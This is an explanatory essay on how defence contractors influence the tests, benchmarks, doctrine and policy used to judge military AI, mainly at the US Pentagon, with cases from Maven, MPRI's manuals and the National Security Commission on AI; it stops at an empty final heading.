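# How defence contractors help set the standards for judging military AI

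## Who decides whether a military AI system is good enough?

Armed forces test equipment before they rely on it, and every test needs a rule for what counts as a pass. Many of those rules are new or unfinished for artificial intelligence (AI), software that does work normally needing human intelligence, such as recognising a vehicle in a photograph. The companies that sell AI, simulators and training systems to armed forces help write the rules. They advise on how forces should use the technology, propose tests, publish scoring systems for AI models and comment on official guidance about when to trust a machine.

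The public record often proves that contractors took part in writing a rule, but seldom that they changed it or that the change let a worse system through. Most of that record is American and centres on the US Department of Defense, or Pentagon, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025. It is also uncertain how much AI the Pentagon uses. Its officials put the number of AI uses across the department at 378 as of February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a study for the Brennan Center for Justice, cites reports of more than 800 projects in 2023 from unclassified spending alone. The military keeps its AI inventories secret, so outsiders cannot reconcile the two figures.

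### Four kinds of rule

An evaluation norm is any written or customary rule about what counts as good enough. The broadest kind is doctrine, a military's official written guidance on how its forces fight and use their equipment. One example is Joint Publication 3-60, the American manual on choosing and striking targets. Doctrine determines how much a mistake matters, though it rarely contains a pass mark. A tool that wrongly flags a tractor as a target wastes an analyst's time if an analyst must confirm every target, but the same error can kill the driver if operators may act on the flag alone.

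A test standard specifies a procedure. Under MIL-STD-810, laboratories expose military equipment to heat, vibration, salt fog and other harsh conditions. A tablet could pass all of these tests even if its software mistook tractors for tanks.

Developers compare AI models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. HalluLens, a benchmark from 2025, measures how often language models make things up. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) cites HalluLens results in which leading models invented answers to between 27 and 85 percent of short factual questions, depending on the model and the task, and to as many as 94 percent of questions about things that do not exist. Companies have since replaced the tested models, which is a recurring problem with benchmarks.

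A trust framework sets out what evidence entitles users to rely on an AI system. The Pentagon published its framework, the *Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway*, in 2022, with 64 lines of work under six headings. Its purpose was partly promotional, since the Pentagon expected trust to overcome hesitancy and so speed up adoption, as GAO explains. Such documents can change quickly. In January 2026, a memorandum from the Secretary of Defense added that responsible AI means using models free of any seller's usage policy that might limit lawful military applications.

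### From requirement to use in the field

Take an imaginary product, an AI tool that watches drone video and draws a box around anything that may be a military target. Real software of this sort exists. Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017, detects and labels objects in imagery and video. In the usual American arrangement, the work of judging such a tool divides like this:

| Step | Who sets the criterion | Who runs the test | Who sees the data | Who decides |
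|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | The service's requirements staff | No formal test; sellers may give demonstrations | Mostly the sellers | Senior officers of the service |
| Contract | The programme office, which manages the purchase | The programme office, comparing bids | The programme office; each bidder knows its own product | The contracting officer |
| Developmental test | The programme office, through the specification | Often the maker, alone or with government engineers | The maker; the government as far as the contract allows | The programme manager |
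| Operational test | The service's test agency, working from the requirement | The same agency, with ordinary troops | The agency, the programme office and, for larger programmes, the Pentagon's operational test office | The agency reports a judgement but does not decide on fielding |
| Fielding | Congress and senior Pentagon officials | No new test | The deciding official's staff | A senior acquisition official |
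| Monitoring in use | The programme office, if anyone | The units using the tool, sometimes with the maker | The units; the maker where it receives the logs | Commanders, and the programme office for updates |

Whether a system passes depends largely on how the requirement is written. Suppose officers ask for a tool that finds 90 percent of military vehicles and wrongly flags no more than 2 percent of everything else. In footage with 10,000 objects, of which 100 are military vehicles, a tool that just meets the requirement finds 90 of them and also flags 198 other objects. Fewer than a third of the objects it flags are military vehicles. If the officers had instead required most flagged objects to be military vehicles, the same tool would fail. Somebody has to choose the measure, the threshold and the kind of footage before any test begins, and officers often learn what to ask for from sellers'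 demonstrations.

The contract turns the requirement into a specification and sets how much the government may examine. An AI system's test logs, training data and internal workings often belong to the seller. Toh and Ayoub question whether the Pentagon has the data it needs to check such systems before buying them and to monitor their performance afterwards.

Developmental testing checks during design whether the system meets its specification. For the video tool, engineers run the software on labelled footage, count misses and false alarms, change the model and run it again. A careful buyer keeps a held-out test set, which the developer never receives and so cannot use to train or tune the model. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), the Pentagon body responsible for AI policy and adoption, mostly writes guidance, including on this testing, and the military services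 and defence agencies carry it out. Its head reported to the Deputy Secretary of Defense until August 2025, when the Pentagon moved the office one level down, under the research and engineering chief. CDAO officials told GAO that their Responsible AI division was responsible for speeding adoption through rigorous assessment and testing and for streamlining policy barriers, aims that can conflict when a test goes badly.

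Operational testing checks whether the system works for its intended use when typical military users operate it in realistic conditions. Each service has its own agency for this, such as the Army Test and Evaluation Command, the Navy's Operational Test and Evaluation Force and the Air Force Operational Test and Evaluation Center. Testers would try the video tool at night, in dust, with decoys on the ground and a poor video link. They would also watch the analysts, who may stop checking the video themselves if the tool is right nine times in ten.

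The Center for a New American Security's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024), which summarises a white paper by American, Indian, European and Chinese experts, recommends testing the whole system, including the people who use it, in conditions as close as possible to real deployment. Toh and Ayoub report that autonomous drones American start-ups sent to Ukraine were error-prone, hard to repair and defeated by fairly basic jamming. Tests should also include time pressure. In O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state, warned that operators have very little time to review the machine's proposals. If an analyst gets five minutes per box in a trial but only a few seconds in a war, the trial has not tested the wartime task.

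The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (the operational test office) sits above the services' agencies. The Pentagon cut its staff sharply in 2025. The office approves operational test plans for the programmes on its oversight list and reports the results to Congress. The list consists mainly of large programmes, so a small AI tool that a unit buys as a prototype or a software subscription may never appear on it.

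A senior acquisition official then decides whether to field the system, weighing the test report against cost and urgency. For major weapons, federal law generally bars full-rate production until initial operational testing is over. The rules for AI software are looser. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy required it to adopt leading companies' new models within 30 days of release, and created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive testing requirements not set by statute. Kane and Chaudhry call the clearing of old barriers long overdue, but they argue that a month is too little time to map how a model fails, and that troops who do not trust a system will bypass it. They also point to a presidential memorandum of June 2026 that made assurance, roughly the work of showing that AI is reliable and controllable, one of its four pillars, but did not assign that work to an office or fund it.

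Once the tool is in use, somebody has to check whether it still performs as it did in the test, and this is the weakest step. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that whether a human or a machine makes the decision matters less than whether anyone checks the result afterwards. Outsiders sometimes do the checking, but years late. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, examined early American experiments with military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that the technology had reduced civilian harm. Harm rose in that period, though the timing alone cannot show that the software caused the rise. According to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, no rule requires the Pentagon to pause, commission an independent audit and account publicly after grave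 civilian harm.

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 provides an example of this gap. According to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026), Pentagon investigators found that old intelligence, stale imagery and reliance on AI-assisted targeting contributed to a strike on the first day that killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. The article also reports that Palantir, which supplies the Maven Smart System used for targeting, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. O'Connor wrote that the Pentagon had still not released its findings as of 26 November, more than four months after members of Congress demanded them (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

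### Who sells military AI

A contractor, or vendor, is any firm that a military pays for goods or services. Traditional arms makers such as Lockheed Martin and General Atomics build aircraft, missiles and radars and are adding AI to them. They have decades of experience with formal weapons testing. One programme that involves them is the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, a fleet of AI-enabled drones meant to fly alongside crewed jets. The Pentagon expects to spend $8.9 billion on the programme from 2025 to 2029.

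Newer defence technology firms built their businesses around software. Palantir, which analyses data, won an Army contract in 2025 worth up to $10 billion. Anduril, which makes autonomous systems, took over a contract worth up to $22 billion for soldiers' augmented-reality headsets. The Army had awarded that contract to Microsoft in 2018, but the partnership failed to produce an effective prototype. Both figures are ceilings, and actual spending may be far lower. Toh and Ayoub found that the Pentagon plans to spend nearly $1.3 billion on one product, the Maven Smart System, through 2029, almost three times its original budget.

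The AI laboratories, which build general-purpose models for the public, came last. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed prototype agreements with the Pentagon in July 2025. On 1 May 2026, after a dispute with Anthropic over the limits it wanted on military use of its model Claude, the Pentagon raised the number of AI vendors with access to its most highly classified networks from one to eight. Kane and Chaudhry see no matching growth in the Pentagon's capacity to evaluate what these vendors supply.

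In practice, military AI systems combine products from different sellers. In the first 24 hours of the Iran war, US Central Command used Claude through Palantir's Maven Smart System to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets. Testing the model and the platform separately would not show how well they work together, so the white paper that CNAS summarises recommends testing the combined system as well as its parts.

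### Why a general-purpose model is harder to judge

A radar has one function, and engineers can measure the distance at which it detects an aircraft of a given size. The radar stays the same after it passes a test, and the government can test it on a range as often as the budget allows.

General-purpose models differ on each of these points. The same model may summarise reports, translate intercepted speech, write code and rank targets, and its reliability varies enormously from task to task, so good summaries are poor evidence that it will give correct coordinates. When a company replaces a model with a new version, the old test results are for a model no longer in use, and a regime that Kane and Chaudhry call "test now, deploy forever" stops making sense. The buyer can often only send questions through the seller's interface and read the answers, while the company keeps the training data,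 the filters around the model and the numerical weights inside it. A military tester in that position cannot easily find out whether the test questions were in the training data, or whether last week's update changed the model's behaviour.

The seller knows most about the product and also gains most from a lenient test. A pass can lead to payment and follow-on orders, while a failure means delay and repairs at the seller's own cost, or the loss of the contract. A company can favour a lenient test without acting in bad faith. If it has designed its system for clear daylight footage, it will naturally think of such footage as the normal case. Government staff also have reason to be lenient, because a programme manager whose purchase fails has to explain the delay. Excluding companies from the process would not remove that pressure.

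Toh and Ayoub nonetheless describe industry leaders taking a larger part in making policy on the acquisition, testing and oversight of technologies in which they have a financial stake. Some argue openly for fewer constraints. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, blames excessive regulation and bureaucracy for the West's loss of deterrence against China. He may be right that the old process was too slow. But the company's own engineers are best placed to tell the Army which vehicles the video tool confuses in snow, and their employer gets paid sooner if the test leaves snow out.

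## Why do governments ask sellers to help write the tests?

Officials turn to sellers because the companies know the technology best, the government has too few specialists of its own, the ordinary process is slow, and American policy has favoured commercial standards since the 1990s. People mostly make these arguments about how the Pentagon buys technology, and they seldom ask outright for companies to write tests. Their reasoning also applies to testing, but how far depends on the company's role.

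Take again the imaginary tool that finds military vehicles in drone video. Its maker could take part in the test in four ways:

- supply information, for example by telling the Army that the software mistakes tractors for tanks in snow
- comment on a test plan that officers have drafted, leaving them free to ignore the comments
- draft the plan itself, for officers to edit and approve
- decide, by setting the pass mark or declaring that the tool has met it

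Whoever drafts a test plan can partly decide what gets tested. A busy officer who receives a finished plan may not notice that it leaves out testing in snow, whereas an officer writing the plan from scratch would have to consider it.

### Companies know how their systems fail

Industry produced nearly 90 percent of notable AI models in 2024, according to Stanford University figures cited in GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026), a review of how federal agencies buy AI. The people who have watched these models fail during development therefore mostly work for companies. The government also has no ready-made test to use. Officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency, told GAO that well-defined, universal AI tests do not exist yet because AI services are so varied and complex.

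Companies need information from the military too. Craig Martell, then the head of CDAO, said the military had failed to fully communicate its AI problems and the solutions it wanted (The Washington Times, 2024). A company that does not know how soldiers will use its product cannot tell them where it is likely to fail.

Shyam Sankar of Palantir has made this case to Congress. In *Testimony Before the Senate Armed Services Subcommittee on Cybersecurity*, Sankar (2023) listed what the Pentagon needs to use AI successfully, including control over changes between model versions, a reliable audit trail, and continuous testing, because models are brittle and decay. His main example of good practice is Maven, where company engineers worked beside soldiers from the start. In a statement to the House the following year, Sankar (2024) quoted a Georgetown University study which found that embedding engineers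 with military operators had helped avoid misunderstandings. That is good evidence for close contact during development, but it does not show that the engineers' presence made the tests of Maven stricter or more accurate.

Palantir also stands to gain from the policies Sankar recommends. Wakeman (2026), in *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work*, reported that a memo ordered agencies to find uses for the company's software but did not address the legally required justifications for buying without competition.

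Buyers also discover faults. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) found that a model for assessing disaster damage from aerial images was poor at distinguishing types of dwelling. They also expected it to be less accurate in regions unlike those in its training images. They told the vendor but kept no record, so GAO warned that other FEMA staff using the same contract might never benefit from the officials' findings.

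Knowing about a fault also doesn't give an engineer the authority to accept it. An engineer can report that the video tool misses one tank in ten, but the military must judge whether that is acceptable, given what else is watching the road and what happens if a tank gets through. The engineer should not see the test footage either. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets purchasing policy, told federal agencies to run independent evaluations on data that the vendor cannot access and that closely resembles the data in real use.

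Sankar (2025) goes further than asking for contact between engineers and troops. He argues, in an essay attached to *Testimony Before the Senate Armed Services Committee*, that the government cannot separate writing requirements from delivering the equipment. His example is Admiral Hyman Rickover, who built the Navy's nuclear submarines and wrote many of the safety standards that he then enforced. Rickover, though, was a naval officer who ran a government office for more than thirty years. His career is a good argument for giving capable officials long tenures and real authority, which Sankar also wants, but a poor one for giving the same authority to a company that earns money when its product passes. In the essay, Sankar proposes more competition between government programmes and does not call for companies to set their own pass marks.

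Sellers' expertise justifies having them supply information and comment on drafts. The case is strong enough that the military should insist on both, but it does not always get even the information. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), an article on GAO's October 2026 review, reports an Air Force complaint that industry partners' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics.

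### The government has too few specialists

A 2023 memo authorised ten Responsible AI posts at CDAO, including one for an AI ethicist. CDAO had filled three of them by February 2026, according to GAO's October findings, reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). CDAO told GAO it was unlikely to fill the others while reorganising.

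Coordination had lapsed as well. The Responsible AI Working Council, which since 2021 has brought together the parts of the Pentagon working on the subject, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. According to Bot Mutiny, CDAO officials blamed other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI. Officials from four parts of the department told GAO that they had run into problems during the gap that collaboration would have helped with. The Air Force, for instance, had trouble learning what others were doing while it built its own oversight system. The council still has no charter setting its duties or how often it meets. As of April 2026, 29 of the 64 lines of work in the 2022 plan were incomplete. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to issue a charter and address the staffing.

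In an evaluation of CDAO's work on AI policy, the Pentagon's internal watchdog found that a directive defining the office's role was still a draft two years after it was due in June 2022 (DoD Inspector General, 2024). Officials blamed the delay on the amount of coordination needed and a shortage of policy staff in the administrative office helping to write it.

These figures cover the people who write guidance and coordinate policy, not testers, most of whom work for the military services. A vacancy at CDAO also does not prove that a company did the work instead. GAO's April review is more relevant. Officials at all five agencies it examined, including the Pentagon, said they lacked access to experts such as data scientists and software engineers. At the Department of Veterans Affairs, officials buying a system to help process benefit claims struggled to write effective criteria for comparing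 bids. Officials in that position might well welcome a vendor's draft.

A short-staffed office has reason to welcome a vendor's draft test plan, but the shortage also makes relying on that draft dangerous. Although three people can read and approve the plan in an afternoon, the office lacks the experts to work out what it leaves out. Short staffing is a good reason to have someone outside the office write the plan, but that need not be the seller. It could be a firm with no product in the competition, a military laboratory, or one of the government-linked research centres that Sankar accuses of competing with industry.

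The government has also caused some of the shortage. The Pentagon cut roughly 78,000 civilian positions in 2025, about a tenth of the total, and GAO found that the department had not evaluated the effects, according to Air Force Times' *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds*. Officials did report strained capacity, according to MeriTalk's coverage of the same findings.

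Buying more AI will not necessarily close the gap. In Inside Defense's *CDAO says employing AI won't save the DOD billets*, CDAO official Streilein predicted that AI would require more staff while giving the department more capability. Sankar, by contrast, told Defense One in *Eighteen ways Palantir wants the Pentagon to change* (2024) that AI offered a huge opportunity for efficiency, including by replacing workers and processes that slow adoption. If some of those workers are evaluators, the military will depend even more on what sellers tell it.

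### Slow tests also cost lives

Cameron Stanley, who now heads CDAO, calls the Pentagon's acquisition system antiquated. In GovCIO Media & Research's *DOW Restructures AI Enterprise to Accelerate Battlefield Innovation*, he said it was designed for building aircraft carriers in ten years, "not AI systems in six months". His colleague Andrew Mapes said in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the Pentagon would need many different companies to help with novel problems. Ender's Foundry, one of the projects CDAO leads under the January 2026 AI strategy, is supposed to speed up simulation and testing.

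Fear of China gives the argument much of its force. *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, contends that Pentagon hesitation often delays wider use of AI while Chinese adoption accelerates. It adds that the Pentagon already has human oversight and other safeguards against catastrophic risks, and that further caution therefore brings little benefit.

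Sankar's evidence comes from war. After visiting Ukraine in February 2023, he told senators that Ukraine had cut the time it took to adopt new software from years and months to weeks and days. He told the House that a tool stuck in a two-year budget cycle has no effect today, however critical it is, and that Americans die because of the delay. He said Palantir's software had reached units in Afghanistan and Iraq through urgent purchasing routes, without which the company could not have stayed in business. In Axios' *Palantir CTO* (2024), he argued that the Pentagon would be better off "spending half as much" twice as fast.

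Most of the delay in these examples comes from budgets and contracts. Leaders at Veterans Affairs told GAO that an ordinary contract can take two years to award, and that the approval process alone can last up to a year. Having a vendor write the test plan would not shorten either.

Testing also takes time, and people can die while it goes on. Suppose a new warning system would save two lives a month if it works, but has a one-in-five chance of a hidden fault that would cause ten deaths a month. A three-month test would reveal the fault. If the army skips the test and fields the system at once, it can expect to save 4.8 lives over those three months (0.8 × 2 × 3). If nobody would notice the fault until the three months are up, the expected loss is 6 lives (0.2 × 10 × 3), so the army should wait. If the troops would notice after one month and switch the system off, the expected loss is 2 lives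 (0.2 × 10 × 1), so the army should go ahead.

With these invented numbers, the result depends on how quickly somebody notices the fault. Sankar's answer is an approach he calls "field-to-learn", in which troops get software early, use it in realistic exercises and report problems, which engineers fix at once. He wants those exercises to take place under the most strenuous conditions possible, which would make them a serious form of testing. But the approach depends on people monitoring the system after troops receive it. When GAO surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI use each, three respondents were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the outputs, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Ten cases cannot represent the whole department, but they give reason not to assume that troops will find faults within a month.

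Maven, Sankar's favourite example, also shows the risks of haste. Officials at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which now runs part of the programme, told GAO that the Pentagon first funded it without well-defined requirements to get new capabilities as fast as possible. They then found that they could not hold vendors to account for the work due each week, and began adding measures of model performance before awarding further contracts. FEMA had a similar experience with a disaster-planning tool. To meet a deadline, it used an existing contract whose terms did not let it require the vendor to test the tool after the award.

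The government can test products quickly and still do the scoring itself. Maven officials gave several vendors small contracts and tried out their products before committing to larger purchases. The General Services Administration, which buys for agencies across the government, repeatedly runs leading models through its own performance tests, partly to see whether a new version is worth its higher price. In both cases companies provide the product and can also provide engineers and test results. The need for speed justifies that much help, and perhaps letting a vendor write the first draft of routine procedures. It doesn't justify letting the vendor choose the pass mark, because that isn't the slow part of the work.

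### American policy has preferred commercial standards since 1994

By the early 1990s the Pentagon had specifications for almost everything it bought. Government Executive's *Reforming the Standards* (1996) described an effort to eliminate more than 30,000 of them, which the magazine blamed for $300 hammers and a 700-page contract for chocolate-chip cookies. The Pentagon expected the cuts to save nearly $1 billion a year. GAO's *Acquisition Reform* (1994) reported that the Pentagon had been trying to rely less on such documents for more than 20 years, with only modest success.

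William Perry, the Secretary of Defense, argued that the country could no longer afford a separate defence industry and needed the advances that commercial firms were making every week. The Department of Defense's *Specifications & Standards*, his memorandum of 29 June 1994, told buyers to use performance specifications, which set out what a product must do and leave the design to its maker. Where that was impractical, they were to use a non-government standard. They could use a military specification only as a last resort and with a waiver.

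Perry encouraged partnerships with industry associations to develop replacement standards, and ordered contract language inviting contractors to propose alternatives to military specifications. He told officials to start with ten management and manufacturing standards that an industry panel had picked out. He also ordered the services to reduce direct oversight by replacing some testing and inspection during development and production with process controls and non-government standards. Government officials still had to approve the alternatives that contractors proposed.

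The case for this policy is strongest where civilians buy the same goods. If a standard for electronic connectors is too lax, airlines and carmakers suffer along with the Air Force and have reason to complain. Hardly any civilian customer needs software that recognises tanks, so the Pentagon would have to spot a lax standard by itself. Performance specifications also make the test more important, because a buyer who no longer dictates the design has little protection except a good test of what the product does.

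Perry made an exception for nuclear propulsion, where a failure could be catastrophic and the Navy had deep expertise. The director of that programme, a post Rickover once held, kept the power to set its specifications. The memorandum did not change operational testing.

Congress wrote a similar preference into law for the whole government in the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995, signed in March 1996. Federal agencies must use technical standards from voluntary consensus bodies unless doing so would be unlawful or impractical. In these bodies, companies, users, academics and officials negotiate a common text. OMB revised Circular A-119, its standing instructions on standards, to put the Act into effect. The circular requires such a body to be open, balance the interests involved and offer a way to appeal. Companies can usually afford to send more engineers than anyone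 else, so a committee that meets those conditions may still favour them.

The Act therefore supports letting companies help draft standards alongside their customers and competitors, while agencies decide whether to use them. An agency that rejects a suitable consensus standard in favour of its own has to explain why, which puts some pressure on it to accept what the committee wrote. But the Act gives no preference to a benchmark or trust framework that one company writes and publishes alone.

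## How do companies influence military doctrine and policy?

A standards committee usually lists its participants, but an Army manual normally names the command responsible for it and not its drafters, so a reader may never learn that a company wrote it. Companies also influence the laws and policies that doctrine must follow, by advising the government, exchanging staff with it, lobbying and sometimes suing.

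### Writing doctrine under contract

The clearest example dates from 1997, when the Army's Training and Doctrine Command hired Military Professional Resources Inc. (MPRI) to write its manuals on the use of contractors in war. MPRI was itself such a contractor, a consulting firm that retired senior officers had founded ten years earlier. Michael B. Williams, the MPRI employee who was the main author of the 2003 edition of one manual, told the Center for Public Integrity, an investigative news organisation, that the Army had supplied some basic guidelines but that for the most part "this was a clean slate". The Army reviewed the draft, sent back revisions and published the result.

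The preface to the U.S. Army's *Contractors on the Battlefield* (2003) names the Combined Arms Support Command as the responsible body and does not mention MPRI. The opening chapter presents contractors as a "force-multiplier" because, when troop numbers are capped, a commander can hire companies for support work and bring more combat units instead. The manual also covers the drawbacks, telling commanders to assess the risks and warning that they may have to divert combat troops to protect contractors.

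In December 2000 Patrick Henry, an assistant secretary of the Army, sharply restricted the use of companies for intelligence work and wrote that the Army should amend its manual *Contractors on the Battlefield* to match. According to the Center for Public Integrity, the 2003 edition has no such restriction, although it is detailed enough to cover contract employees' shoes. Companies later did sensitive intelligence work in Iraq, and the Army's report on the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib noted the involvement of civilian contractors.

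Williams replied that MPRI had known of "some memo" but had received no definite instructions, and that the restriction belonged in a different manual. MPRI had published that manual in 1999, before Henry wrote the memo. A spokesman for Training and Doctrine Command said that, as far as he knew, memos were not Army policy, but an Army spokeswoman told the Associated Press that the ban was current policy. Six days after the Center first asked, the command could not say whether it had passed Henry's instructions to MPRI.

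MPRI drafted the manual, but the omission may have been the Army's mistake. The omission alone also can't explain Abu Ghraib, because Henry's restriction applied whether or not the manual repeated it. Dan Guttman, a contracting expert who advised the Center for Public Integrity, said that contractors routinely prepare official documents and that the public is entitled to know when they do and what other interests they serve. The Army issued a successor to the manual, *Operational Contract Support Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures* (2011), eight years later.

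The Army still pays companies to help with doctrine. In 2017 it picked ten to compete for up to $231 million of work for the Combined Arms Center in Kansas (Adams, 2017). They included Booz Allen Hamilton, a large consultancy, and Cubic, which makes military training systems. AFCEA's *Army Contracts Education and Doctrine Services* lists seven small firms that can compete for $145 million of similar work until April 2028. Both contracts also cover training strategies, teaching and research on human subjects, so we can't tell from the totals how much the Army spends on doctrine alone. In *Education, Doctrine, and Instruction for Intelligence Efforts (EDIF-IE)* (2023), the U.S. Army Contracting Command sought a single small firm for the Army's intelligence school, under a contract worth up to an estimated $48.5 million. Two of the five topics listed are "Doctrine Production" and "Doctrine Development".

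A small firm with no AI to sell has little reason to write lenient rules about AI, but it depends on the Army for its next order, so it has a reason to write whatever the officer in charge wants. Cubic's position was more like MPRI's, because Cubic sells the kind of equipment that training doctrine covers. The contract announcements don't show which firm worked on which manual, so they aren't enough to link a clause about AI to any of them.

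AI suppliers may soon have a more direct part in drafting doctrine. *Army doctrine writers embrace AI to speed knowledge to the force* (Stenson, 2026), an Army article, reports that the Army's Combined Arms Doctrine Directorate already uses AI tools and is working with "industry partners" on one made for doctrine writers. One officer described giving a tool some initial thoughts and getting back three paragraphs, of which the writers kept one sentence. Richard Creed, the directorate's head, said humans would review every line. One error shows why such review is needed. A model based a test question on an outdated manual, and the user caught the mistake only through their own expertise. The directorate expects the new tool to be especially helpful at the Army's specialist schools, where staff and time are often scarce.

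Products can shape doctrine even if their makers never speak to a doctrine writer. The U.S. Army's *Army adapts doctrine force-wide, integrating drone lessons to achieve ‘drone dominance’* explains that the Army now fields new drones first and then revises its doctrine from soldiers' experience. This is a sensible way to learn about a new weapon, but soldiers can only learn from the equipment they have. A unit whose video tool draws boxes around possible targets will write procedures for checking the boxes, and may never work out how to search the rest of the picture.

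### The National Security Commission on AI

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018 to recommend how the United States should develop AI for its security. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired it, and the other 14 members included senior people from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. In 2022 the Pentagon awarded those four companies a cloud-computing contract worth up to $9 billion, according to Toh and Ayoub. The contract is weak evidence of influence, because the Pentagon had announced in 2018, before the commission gave any advice, that it planned to buy commercial cloud services.

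Toh and Ayoub report that more than 100 of the commission's recommendations became law in 2021. Its final report also called for "more agile acquisition, budget and oversight processes", a passage quoted in *From blitzkrieg to blitzscaling* (2025) by Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London. Schmidt, who chaired the commission, held investments in several military ventures, including the software start-up Rebellion Defense. From 2016 he also chaired the Defense Innovation Board, another advisory body, which later proposed ethical principles for the Pentagon's AI.

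CNBC reported in October 2022 that Schmidt had helped write AI laws without publicly disclosing his investments in AI start-ups. Slashdot's *Google's Eric Schmidt Helped Write AI Laws Without Disclosing Investments* quotes the opening of that report. Newsio, apparently drawing on the same reporting, says Schmidt and entities connected to him made more than 50 investments in AI companies during his chairmanship. The Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry* lists among his connections with Chinese AI a $17 million investment that his foundation made in 2019, while he was publicly warning about China's use of the technology.

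These reports do not show that Schmidt broke a rule or that an investment changed a recommendation. Someone with stakes in dozens of AI companies gains from almost any policy that leads the government to buy more AI, including policies that are good for the country. This makes self-interest very hard to detect in the commission's advice, which is why outsiders wanted to see how the members had reached their recommendations.

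The commission held no public meetings in its first year. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) began requesting its records in February 2019 and sued that September under the Freedom of Information Act and the Federal Advisory Committee Act. The first requires agencies to hand over existing records on request, and the second requires advisory bodies to announce their meetings, open them to the public and publish their papers. In *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Judge Trevor McFadden refused to dismiss the claims for records. His second ruling, *EPIC v. Nat’l Sec. Comm’n on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), also required the commission to meet in public because its members were not federal employees, as Bloomberg Law's *AI Panel Led by Former Google Head Must Meet in Open* (2020) explains. The two sides settled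 in July 2021, after the commission had delivered its final report. EPIC (2021) credits the lawsuit with forcing the commission to hold public meetings.

Readers can match the commission's published recommendations with clauses in the laws that followed, but they can't trace a recommendation back to a company in the same way, partly because the commission's first year was closed to the public. In the commission's defence, Congress had asked for expert advice on a technology that industry understood best, and was free to ignore that advice. The chairman of the House Armed Services Committee had appointed Schmidt, and both parties backed the resulting laws.

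According to EPIC, Schmidt, his co-chair Robert Work and the commission's executive director then founded the Special Competitive Studies Project with money from one of Schmidt's funds. The project is a private organisation, so the open-meetings law that EPIC used does not apply to it. It held an AI exhibition in Washington in June 2025 (Goldman, 2025, *Big AI isn't just lobbying Washington—it's joining it*).

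### People who move between companies and government

In June 2025 the Army made four technology executives lieutenant colonels in a new Reserve unit, Detachment 201. The four are Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, and Kevin Weil and Bob McGrew, both formerly of OpenAI. They help guide the Army's AI strategy and advise soldiers on using the technology. The Army says they will have no part in its contracts with companies. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *The rise of the military-technology complex*, Toh and Ayoub argue that the executives' advice could still lead the Army to use more of their companies' products.

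Advisers who are kept away from contracts can still influence the requirement, which is written earlier. For example, an adviser might persuade the Army that all drone video should pass through a single data platform. If the Army then adds this to the requirement for the video tool, a company that already sells such a platform has an advantage before anyone bids. The advice might be sound, but outsiders would struggle to judge it because advice given in conversation leaves no draft to compare with the final policy. Toh and Ayoub do not identify any clause that came from the four officers.

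Michael Obadal, a former senior director at Anduril, became under secretary of the Army in September 2025, with responsibility for its business operations and acquisition strategy. He has said he will give up his remaining Anduril stock and recuse himself from most matters affecting the company's financial interests. That should remove the most obvious conflicts, such as deciding whether to buy an Anduril drone, but his recusal might not cover general policy. For example, if the Army considered shortening the tests for all autonomous drones, he might still take part in the decision, even though Anduril would benefit along with its competitors.

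Other senior officials have similar backgrounds. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists cites Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defense, who co-founded a private equity firm that invests heavily in Pentagon contractors, and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, who was an executive at the AI company Scale AI. Their careers in industry may have shaped their opinions, but that does not show the opinions are wrong.

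Officials also leave the Pentagon to work in industry. GAO reported in 2021 that 14 of the largest contractors employed more than 1,700 former senior and acquisition officials from the Pentagon in 2019. Venture capital firms, which invest in young companies, employ more than 50 former Pentagon officials, according to press reports that Schwarz cites. An official who hopes for such a job might hesitate to criticise a future employer's product. These head counts don't show how often that happens or link a particular official to a particular rule.

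Christian Brose's career illustrates the case for letting people move between government and industry. He was staff director of the Senate Armed Services Committee and is now Anduril's chief strategy officer. In a 2020 book quoted by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Brose described service members juggling a dozen chat windows and retyping information from one machine into another. A company can build better software if its staff have watched service members do this, and can lobby better if they know how Congress writes a defence bill.

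### Lobbying and lawsuits

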